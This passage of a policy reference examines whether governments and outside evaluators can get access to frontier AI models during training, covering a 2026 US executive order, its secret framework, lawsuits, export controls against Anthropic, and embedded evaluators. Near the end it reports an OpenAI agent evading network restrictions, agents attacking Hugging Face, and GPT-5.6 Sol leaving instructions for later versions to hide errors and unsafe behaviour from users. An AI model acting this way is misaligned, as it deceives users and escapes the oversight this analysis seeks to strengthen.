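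The first item of the voluntary framework in section 3(b) would let developers "engage the Federal Government to determine whether model(s) under development" are covered. This is the only part of section 3 that clearly applies to models in training. The order doesn't define "under development", which could mean anything from early pretraining to the last week of safety testing. It also doesn't specify what the developer would provide. The developer could give the NSA a checkpoint to test, run some tests itself and send the scores, or describe the planned model and ask for an opinion. Only the first would count as mid-training access. Because the benchmark is classified, the government would probably have to run the full tests itself or clear company staff to run them, which makes it somewhat more likely that the developer would hand over a checkpoint.

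A model that falls below the threshold after 50 days of pretraining could exceed it after reinforcement learning on coding tasks, so an early result may not hold. The order sets no date for a second check and lets the developer decide when to request the first.

The next item would let developers give the government access to covered models "for a period of up to 30 days" before they plan to release them to "other trusted partners". Because 30 days is the maximum, three days of access would also fit the wording. The order counts back from release to the partners, which can be weeks before public release, though some news reports counted back from public release. If partners got a model 30 days before the public did, the government could get it up to 60 days before public release.

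This access applies only to covered models, so the 30 days can't begin until someone decides that a model is covered. A developer that wants to give the government the full period must ask whether its model is covered more than 30 days before its partners get it. That is a good reason to expect some contact during training, although the developer could make its case with test scores alone.

Under the last item, developers and the government would choose the trusted partners together. The stated aims are to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere the order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of infrastructure operators. A bank can't defend its network with a half-trained model, so partners will usually get access near the end of development.

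Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" on the development, publication, release or distribution of AI models. Since the list includes development, agencies can't use section 3 to require a developer to get permission before starting or continuing a training run. The clause doesn't limit powers that agencies have under other laws.

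### Where the 30-day and 90-day windows fall

An earlier version would have given the government much more time. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026) described a draft in May under which developers would share models, also voluntarily, at least 90 days before public release. O'Brien reported for the Associated Press, in *Trump signs executive order*, that Trump postponed a signing ceremony over concerns that a similar policy could dull America's technological edge. He signed the final order less than two weeks later.

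To see how much the change matters, suppose a developer spends 100 days on pretraining, 60 on post-training and 20 on final testing, with no further training. Training ends on day 160, and trusted partners get the model on day 181. The table shows when a full window would start under each version.

| Version | Release that the window counts back from | Window starts | Training left inside the window |
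|---|---|---|---|
| Signed order, 30 days | Release to trusted partners, day 181 | Day 151 | 10 days of post-training |
| May draft, 90 days, if the public gets the model at the same time as partners | Public release, day 181 | Day 91 | 10 days of pretraining and 60 of post-training |
| May draft, 90 days, if the public gets the model 30 days after partners | Public release, day 211 | Day 121 | 40 days of post-training |

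The number of training days in a window is the window's length minus the gap between the end of training and the release. In the first row the gap is 20 days, which leaves 10 days of training. If final testing took 30 days or more, a 30-day window would include no training.

The draft also set a minimum time between sharing a model and releasing it, whereas the order sets a maximum. Under the draft, a developer following the schedule above would have had to share its model by day 91 if it released to everyone at once. Under the order, the window opens no earlier than day 151 and could open on day 180.

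The time between the end of training and release is mostly unknown. The private tester SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before its public release, and OpenAI seems to have largely settled the model's weights by then. If so, a 30-day window before that release would have included at most about 8 days of training. A 30-day window could include any pretraining only if a developer finished all its post-training and final testing in less than 30 days.

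### What is left to the US institute

The order doesn't mention the US institute, then called CAISI, although four weeks earlier NIST had presented it as industry's main government contact for testing. The lead agencies consult the Secretary of Commerce, through the director of NIST, on section 3 as a whole. But section 3(a) doesn't name NIST among those the NSA director consults on the threshold.

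CAISI can still test models under its own agreements with developers, and the published wording of those agreements doesn't limit testing to cyber capabilities. A developer could therefore give the same model to the NSA under the order and to CAISI under its agreement. The order doesn't specify whether the two would share results or which would test first. CAISI's agreements could also allow earlier access than the order does, since their published wording doesn't limit how early access can begin.

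The order could give the government information about training without giving it access to models still being trained. The Congressional Research Service noted that participating companies may face more probing questions about model architecture, training data and red-teaming results.

### The unpublished framework

Agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, according to a White House official quoted two days later in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. CBS News, in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, also obtained confirmation that the framework was final, but no details of its contents.

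On 4 August, officials went through the document with companies in Washington. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended, according to Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, in Fortune. *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, an AFP story in The Standard, adds Google. Attending a briefing doesn't commit a company to taking part, and no list of participants appears to be public. Forlini couldn't tell whether the framework was final or a draft. The government has since dated its copy 31 July, which supports the official's account.

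According to people briefed on the meetings, cited in Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed-source models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. Both are vaguer than the order's test of cyber capability, although the classified threshold may define them more precisely.

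Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are exempt. Officials told companies that they were considering whether to include them, according to *SCOOP: Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026). Some companies that work with open models worried that the exemption would lead customers to choose closed models that appeared to have government approval, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

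Under the reported rules for the 30-day review, models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs and limited employee access. Fortune took this to mean that a company's own staff couldn't freely use its model while the government examined it. Engineers need constant access to a model during post-training to load new versions and adjust how the grader scores them, so strict limits would make it hard to continue training during the review. The rules therefore seem better suited to a finished model. But if the limits apply only to the copy under review, the developer could keep training another copy.

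Basic questions remained open more than a month after the framework was complete. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported on 9 September that sources still didn't know how companies should engage the government, who would review the models or how to define a covered model. One source summed up the government's definition as "you know what I mean". These gaps make it hard for a developer to find out whether a model under development is covered. A White House official said only that work with industry on implementation was continuing.

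### What the lawsuit has produced

The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the framework's text on 1 September and asked the court for all the records, or reasons for withholding them, by 30 September. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that the order classifies only the method for deciding which models are covered, not the framework for reviewing them. It also argues that new models were already passing through the review, so without quick disclosure the public would learn the rules too late to influence how the government applied them.

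The first release came within two weeks. It ran to 132 pages, but the government had redacted nearly everything, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* by the AI researcher Marcus (2026). The pages revealed almost nothing except that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, were involved in the discussions.

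On 15 September Protect Democracy narrowed its records request to the framework's text, the documents identifying trusted partners, the legal basis for the program, and the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE. GOLD EAGLE is a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the administration set up under the same order.

The government withheld all the records in its reply of 30 October, but their index gives some clues about how the review works. According to Bot Mutiny, the government cites a draft executive order dated 24 May as its record on legal authority. Messages to AI labs about trusted partners run from 25 June to 17 September, and the index describes the partners as cleared for pre-release access to a covered model.

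The messages are the best public evidence that part of the order is in use. They began five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were clearing partners while still writing the rules. The description also implies that the government has treated at least one model as covered. But the messages concern who may use a model shortly before release, and they don't show whether any developer had asked about a model in training. Protect Democracy hadn't requested such inquiries, so their absence from the index is little evidence that none exist.

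The government doesn't appear to have published the framework by early December 2026. Pressure to do so may increase in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to industry. A committee could subpoena the text.

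### Models the government has seen before release

Public sources name two models that the government was involved with before their release in the summer of 2026, but both came out before the framework was complete. Forlini reported that the government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 debuted on 9 July. On 21 July, Google said it had given the government early access to Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber.

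GPT-5.6 is the closest public example of a developer discussing an unreleased model with the government at length. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cited a source saying that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic suspended its two models on 12 June, which means the work began at least 27 days before GPT-5.6's debut. The White House knew about the model's capabilities, but the report doesn't establish whether officials had access to the model itself or whether OpenAI was still training it. Sam Altman told OpenAI staff that the limited release the government had asked for was "not our preferred long term model".

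In July CNBC reported that the administration had begun choosing which companies could use new models early, a decision that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. The story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), also cites a White House official who said the government doesn't approve companies' AI releases. These accounts could both be accurate if the government controls the list of early users but leaves the public launch to the developer.

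GPT-6 Astra is a likely candidate for review under the finished framework. OpenAI released it on 3 September, while officials were still sending labs messages about trusted partners. That month the White House also reportedly asked for new models to be kept from British testers until US authorities had reviewed them, which implies that reviews were under way. But no public source confirms that any review followed the framework, or gives the date the government received a model under it. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* in October that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

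### Arguments over secrecy and voluntary review

The administration's main argument for a voluntary process is competition. The order's opening section rejects "overly burdensome regulation", and Trump told reporters in late July that he didn't want restrictions that meant "all of a sudden we come in second to China". The administration took a similar approach in September's White House Accord, in which six companies made voluntary pledges about their own controls and audits (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Agencies can also start a voluntary process without waiting for Congress to pass a law.

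The government defends the secrecy by arguing that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the names of trusted partners come from confidential customer lists. Keeping the threshold secret has a reasonable purpose. If the government published its tests, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and hostile states could learn which capabilities worried the US most. The argument is weaker for a seven-page procedure that officials have already discussed with a group of companies.

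Critics object to the combination of secret rules and voluntary participation. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling". *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen groups from across the political spectrum, including Americans for Prosperity and Public Citizen, asked the White House to release it. They argued that secrecy could entrench the most powerful labs. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking for three possible gaps that the Congressional Research Service identified in a voluntary scheme: developers declining to take part, criteria that are too narrow, and reviews that are too short.

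Others doubt that participation is really voluntary. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*, a legal commentary, warned that refusing could bring national security scrutiny and damage a company's reputation. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, objected instead that the US still lacked a "statutory, predictable process", and that a voluntary framework for closed models put the uncertainty on a handful of companies.

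The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on the NSA, which both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. No outside body with the relevant expertise can catch its mistakes. This is a serious weakness, because if the NSA set the threshold too high, dangerous models would not be covered, developers would have no reason to offer them for review, and the mistake would leave no visible trace. The order leaves some doubt about whether the NSA assesses each model, since it gives the director the decision on the threshold without separately naming who does the assessments. But it names nobody else, so the Federation's reading is the natural one.

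The NSA may also want to use the models it assesses. The Congressional Research Service noted that three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. That gives the NSA useful experience with frontier models but also an interest in their release.

The Federation proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards, while government agencies keep the final say. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. It concedes that another assessor would take more time and money, but argues that this is manageable because these centers already have secure facilities and defense contracts. Time could be a problem in a 30-day review, but the assessor would have more of it if developers brought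 their models to the government during training, as section 3(b) allows.

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, has argued that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The centers that the Federation names would largely address his objection about clearances. His American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November with the New York Republican Mike Lawler, would instead make NSA reviews mandatory and extend them to chemical, biological and radiological risks, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers would also have to provide information about a model's training, but the review would take place before initial release, as it does under the order. The Commerce Department would write the regulations and the NSA would conduct the reviews, which would partly separate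 the two jobs.

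## Whether voluntary terms can secure access during training

The institutes' agreements with developers are voluntary, so an institute sees a model in training only if the developer thinks sharing it is worthwhile. A developer willing to share a finished model may still have good reasons to withhold a half-trained one.

### What a developer gains and risks

Government testers can tell a developer things it couldn't find out by itself. Testers with security clearances can draw on secret knowledge of weapons or of foreign hackers' methods. They may also notice flaws that the company's own staff missed, as CAISI did with ChatGPT agent. Companies that join the review under Executive Order 14409 may get closer security cooperation with defense and civilian agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service.

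Granting access can also improve a company's standing with the government, and therefore with its customers. Nick Patience, an analyst at The Futurum Group, told CIO Dive that the May 2026 agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI were political insurance for corporate buyers. He saw a "massive contagion risk" in choosing a vendor without favored status at the Commerce Department and NIST, especially for businesses seeking federal contracts.

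The most serious risk is a leak. Every institute that holds a copy of a model, or detailed records about one, gives attackers another target. The Congressional Research Service warned that malicious actors might go after the sensitive model details that federal systems accumulate.

Testing also takes engineers' time, because someone has to set up access and answer the testers' questions. During a training run, the same engineers may be keeping the run going. A review can delay a launch too. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* (2026) notes that the order doesn't specify what happens if a review turns up a national security concern.

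Testers may also find something the developer would rather not have on record. A company that discovers a problem itself can decide whom to tell and when, but if a government finds it, officials may expect the company to act, and legislators may later ask for the evidence.

### A simple model of the decision

The following model is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. A developer grants access when

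B + qD > C + pL

B is the direct benefit of being tested, such as expertise and fixes. If the developer refuses, q is the chance that the refusal becomes known and D is the resulting harm to the company. C is the effort of providing access, p is the chance of a leak, and L is the loss if a leak happens. The developer's expected gain from agreeing is B + qD, which includes the harm it avoids by not refusing, and its expected burden is C + pL.

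Suppose that B = 1, D = 20, C = 2, p = 0.01 and L = 300. The cost of access is then 2 + 3 = 5, and the developer agrees only if q is above 0.2. Near release, a refusal would probably become public, because journalists and customers are watching and many system cards mention outside testing. If q = 0.8, the left side is 1 + 16 = 17 and the developer agrees. In the middle of training, few outsiders know that the model exists. If q = 0.1, the left side is 1 + 2 = 3 and the developer refuses, even though it values testing just as much.

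The table adds three variations.

| Situation | B + qD | C + pL | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release (q = 0.8) | 17 | 5 | Agrees |
| Mid-training (q = 0.1) | 3 | 5 | Refuses |
| Mid-training, but a known refusal costs three times as much (D = 60) | 7 | 5 | Agrees |
| Mid-training, but the chance of a leak is one in 500 (p = 0.002) | 3 | 2.6 | Agrees |
| A run that hardly anyone outside knows of, with the tripled cost (q = 0.01, D = 60) | 1.6 | 5 | Refuses |

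A government can get access to a training run it knows about by making refusal damaging for the developer, but this does very little if the run is secret, because no one would hear of the refusal. Better security at the testing institute helps in either case, because it makes granting access less risky for the developer.

The model leaves out the possible cost of unwelcome findings. If a mid-training test had a one-in-ten chance of turning up something that cost the developer 30, the expected cost of access would rise from 5 to 8. The test might instead save money by catching a fault before the developer spent more on the run, which would raise B. The values would probably also change during training. A half-trained checkpoint is worth less to a thief than a finished model, but news of an unannounced model may be worth more to a rival.

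Real developers can also offer a compromise, such as sharing test scores or letting testers work under supervision on company premises. They deal with the same institute for years, so one refusal can affect later requests. They also deal with more than one government, and pleasing one can annoy another. For example, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers.

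### Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-documented dispute over whether an institute tested a model before its release concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released on 25 March 2025. Google had given UK AISI access to earlier generations of Gemini. Fortune (2025) reported that April that when journalists asked whether either institute had evaluated the new model, Google didn't address the question in its statement.

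Google published a short model card 22 days after the release. In a longer update on 28 April, it mentioned outside testers without naming them. In late August, the company told TIME that it had shared the model with UK AISI only after the release.

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google in an open letter of breaking the Seoul commitments, in which companies had promised to explain whether outside bodies, including government institutes, were involved in testing their models. Google replied that its models undergo checks by UK AISI and others "as part of our development process" and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". A reader could easily take this to mean that UK AISI had tested the model before release.

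Part of the dispute was about what counts as a release. Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, had said the model lacked a safety report because it was an "experimental" release, although Google had already rolled it out to all its free users. The letter, organized by the campaign group PauseAI UK (2025), asked Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible. According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, it also asked Google to name the testers for each release and give the exact testing timelines. If developers published those dates, outsiders could calculate the lead times, which are now mostly unknown.

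The public took about five months to learn that UK AISI hadn't tested Google's model before release, and the consequences for the company seem to have been mild. Google received a critical letter and some bad press. That December it signed a memorandum with the UK government that promised UK AISI "priority technical access", perhaps partly in response to the criticism. In the cost-benefit model, if the penalty for a known refusal were 5 instead of 20, the benefits of access at release would only equal the drawbacks. This suggests that D = 20 may be too high for a developer that delays access rather than refusing it outright.

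No comparable case involving xAI appears to be public. TIME noted in August 2025 that the company hadn't published a safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July, but an institute could still have tested the model. NIST announced xAI's agreement with CAISI only in May 2026, so xAI may not have promised any access when it released Grok 4.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped this pledge. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

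Anthropic presumably judged that keeping the promise would be worse for it than the criticism for publicly dropping it. This is only indirect evidence about access, since pausing a training run while rivals carry on is a much bigger sacrifice than giving an institute a checkpoint. But it shows that a voluntary commitment may not survive strong competition, even when everyone can see the company withdraw it.

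The change also affects what an institute could achieve with early access. If it found a dangerous capability halfway through a run, it would report to a company that hadn't promised to stop. Companies sometimes stop anyway, as OpenAI did in September 2026 after one of its agents got around network restrictions.

### Government leverage without a statute

No federal law requires testing, but the US government has powers that can hurt a developer. In 2026 it used two of them against Anthropic, one of the first companies to sign a testing agreement.

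#### Procurement and the Defense Department's designation

The federal government can decide whose products it buys and, to some extent, whose products its contractors use. TechTarget warned that the review under Executive Order 14409 might become an unofficial requirement for companies with federal contracts.

The dispute with Anthropic began in February 2026, when the company refused to drop its limits on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In March, the government declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's summary, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). This allowed the government to prohibit contractors from using Anthropic's products.

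The courts have split on the two designations. In August, a California judge ruled that one was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The second ruling lets the Defense Department keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

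Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

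Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), a Romanian article that draws on Al Jazeera and Reuters. No court has confirmed the figure. The company still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, so a developer of this size can evidently survive the exclusion.

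The designation had nothing to do with testing, and Anthropic's work with CAISI didn't protect the company. Patience took the case as proof that the government can still sanction a vendor whose ethics clash with national security demands. Developers may conclude that giving access earns them less goodwill than they had hoped. In the model, this means they lose less by refusing.

The appeals court's reasoning could matter more for training. According to the law firm, the court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. If the military sees a supplier's control over training as a security risk, it might ask to inspect that training as a condition of a contract, though nothing public suggests it has done so.

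#### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department's directive of 12 June 2026 came closer to testing this question. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

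Officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon had reported it, according to the CNN story *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Anthropic objected that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. In the weeks before the launch, it had tested the safeguards with the US government, UK AISI and private testers for thousands of hours in total. None of them had found a universal jailbreak.

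Anthropic had extensive government testing before release and still lost its product overnight. The government lifted the controls 18 days later, after obtaining new promises. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", including for future models. According to SecurityBrief, Anthropic also offered designated government partners expanded early access to models and safeguards for pre-release testing, along with dedicated staff and computing power for joint research.

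This is the clearest public case of government pressure leading a developer to promise more access. But the promise is about testing before release, and the published wording does not specify when access begins. "Expanded early access" could mean a few more days with a finished model, or it could include checkpoints.

Less formal pressure worked on OpenAI, which held GPT-5.6 back from the public for about two weeks at the government's request, TechTarget reported. OpenAI and Anthropic have since pushed the administration to replace case-by-case decisions with a codified process for reviewing new models, according to Axios. Anthropic went further in its June statement, saying the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a fair and transparent statute, though that power would not extend to training.

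The legal basis for using export controls in this way is unsettled. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that these controls were designed for goods, software and technical information that cross borders, whereas a frontier model's weights stay in the United States and customers abroad use the model through the cloud. A developer might win in court but would be without its product until then. Anthropic complied on the day it received the directive.

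#### Runs that nobody outside knows of

Export controls could probably affect a training run if officials knew about it. The June directive covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so a similar order on an unfinished model could bar some of its engineers from working on it and perhaps stop the run.

But the government would have to know that the model existed and have some reason to worry about it. In June, officials acted on a report about a product that customers were already using. People outside the company can't report a jailbreak in a checkpoint they have never seen. An institute also can't ask for a checkpoint from a run it hasn't heard of, so the developer never has to refuse.

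In the model, threats raise D but not q. If q is 0.01, D would have to exceed 400, or 20 times its original value, for the developer to agree. Pressure could even lower q, because a company that expects officials to use its test results against it has more reason to keep quiet about what it is training. This effect is hard to observe, and there is no public evidence that any developer has responded this way.

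### Whether the institutes could use earlier access

If developers started offering checkpoints, the US institute would be poorly equipped to use them. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (8 November 2026) put the US institute's funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (mid-2026) put the UK institute's funding at almost six times the US institute's and its staff at more than three times the size.

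The two ratios probably differ because Transformer also counted a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal technology fund. This brought the US total for 2026 to about $15 million. Both ratios imply a UK budget of roughly $80–90 million.

The US institute's funding has stayed at $10 million for three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would provide $20 million a year, though he thinks the institute needs closer to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed at a House hearing that it needed more money and said it was hard to recruit experts who could easily earn more in the private sector.

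The institute also lacks a permanent leader. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. Transformer attributed the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

In June, the administration also stopped the institute from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. The Associated Press found that the institute still wasn't publishing in November.

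The Associated Press also reported that officials at the institute had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials who spoke anonymously, so the claim is less certain than the funding figures. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and money.

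Direct reporting to the White House could make a developer more reluctant to share an unfinished model. A bad result at that stage might mean little, because later training could remove the problem, but a political official might not see it that way. Anthropic has particular reason to worry because it has fought two court cases against the administration. The halt in publication could make developers more willing to share, since they have less to fear from a finding that stays private.

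Testing during training would also give the institute much more work. If five developers each trained two major models a year and offered four checkpoints from each run, the institute would receive 40 checkpoints a year. Up to May 2026 it had probably been completing about two evaluations a month, or roughly 24 a year, and many of those may have been narrower than a full test of a new model.

The institute has some strengths. Transformer described its technical staff as widely thought to be among the best in Washington and named Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, as its head of AI safety. It was still testing frontier models in mid-2026. The bigger problem may be that other officials and the developers can ignore its results. It seems to have tested one of Anthropic's suspended models days before the June directive, but its findings apparently had little effect on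 the decision.

UK AISI is better equipped than the US institute. OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that the US institute found, according to Transformer. The comparison may be unfair, because the US institute could have reported its findings privately or in classified form. But even UK AISI often has only a few days with a model before release. It would probably have to hire more staff or test less thoroughly to follow several training runs at once.

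### The cases for and against voluntary terms

Voluntary agreements started quickly. UK AISI was testing models within about three months of its launch, and the US institute had its first two agreements nine months after its creation. Legislation has been much slower. The draft Great American AI Act, which would require frontier companies to have a licensed auditor and authorize $100 million for the US institute, had almost no chance left of passing in this Congress before anyone introduced it, according to Transformer.

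Access also became deeper. In 2024 the institutes had a limited period with an early version of o1, and in the summer of 2025 UK AISI worked with OpenAI on its safeguards every week. The US institute had agreements with two developers in 2024 and five in 2026. None of this required a new law, and the parties could change the terms as they learned what was useful.

A company may also be more open with a partner than with a regulator. Anthropic gave government testers a list of known weaknesses in its classifiers, and it might have been more careful about writing such a list if the testers could fine it. A law also wouldn't necessarily bring earlier access. The mandatory reviews that Gottheimer and Lawler have proposed would take place before a model's initial release, as the voluntary ones do.

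The main counterargument is that voluntary access tends to grow where it suits developers. Fixing safeguards before launch benefits the company directly and reveals little about how it trains its models. Giving access during training would burden the company more and bring less immediate benefit. The progress from 2024 to 2025 is therefore good evidence that voluntary testing can improve, but weak evidence that it will extend to training runs.

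Access can also end, as UK AISI found in September 2026, so an institute can't easily plan staff and equipment around it. Companies that cooperate bear costs that rivals can avoid by declining. Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI UK, told TIME in 2025 that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and called for regulation. Peter Kyle said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share safety tests, but as technology secretary he signed memoranda that don't bind them.

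Some improvements wouldn't need a law. A company could publish the date each institute first received a model and the date of the model's last training run, which would make late access visible and raise q. An institute could test checkpoints on the developer's own computers, under the developer's security, to lower the risk of a leak. Officials could also promise not to punish a company over results from unfinished models. After the events of 2026, though, a developer might want that promise in a statute before relying on it.

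## Other routes to access during training

The institutes see only what developers choose to show them, but there are other routes into a training run. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let private assessors work inside their companies, and several laws and bills also touch on training. These routes differ in whether they explicitly mention training, who gets access, what they can see or use, and what happens if a developer refuses.

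### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the US centre, isn't among the signatories. Meta signed the accord, though it wasn't part of the testing agreements announced in May.

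Companies that train frontier models commit to four layers of control. They monitor their models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment", with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. A committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

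The accord mentions training, unlike the published wording of the US centre's agreements. But the company does the monitoring, and the auditor examines the controls, which may not require access to a checkpoint. Before OpenAI's training incident of 20 September, for example, an auditor could have tested the automatic stop that later failed, without querying the model.

The accord gives the government no access. Business Standard noted that the accord doesn't establish a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, so each company can choose its auditor and negotiate what the auditor sees. A company that ignores the accord faces no legal penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", and the signatories accepted that writing the measures into law might eventually make sense.

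### The September pledges on embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with continuing access to its systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in a September essay to bring such evaluators into his company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the pledges as a commitment to give outsiders employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Apollo, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, was hoping to become one of these evaluators, so it had an interest in reading the pledges broadly.

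Private testers had been getting access much later than that. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, evaluated the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about the results.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues against testing only the final checkpoint. Apollo argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release, and that many depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. It also cites models' awareness of being tested. The paper's main example is the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which arose much earlier in development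 than outsiders usually start testing.

During its training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behavior from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which summarized findings published by OpenAI. A tester with the final checkpoint might discover that the model leaves these instructions, but would need earlier checkpoints to learn when it began doing so and training records to learn what encouraged it.

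### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR the broadest access announced so far. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing the redacted content.

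These terms compare METR's access to that of a team of employees and don't mention checkpoints. If Anthropic's risk assessors examine models during training, METR presumably can too, but if they start later, METR might as well. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic said embedded evaluators could observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds its models. This makes mid-training access likely, though no public source confirms that METR has tested a model during training.

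Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of the inspectors regulators station permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The comparison fits METR's daily work better than its legal position, because bank inspectors work for a public authority that can punish a bank for obstructing them, while METR's access depends on an agreement with the company it assesses.

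Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August risk report, which doesn't require access to a model in training. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information than those in the lowest and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

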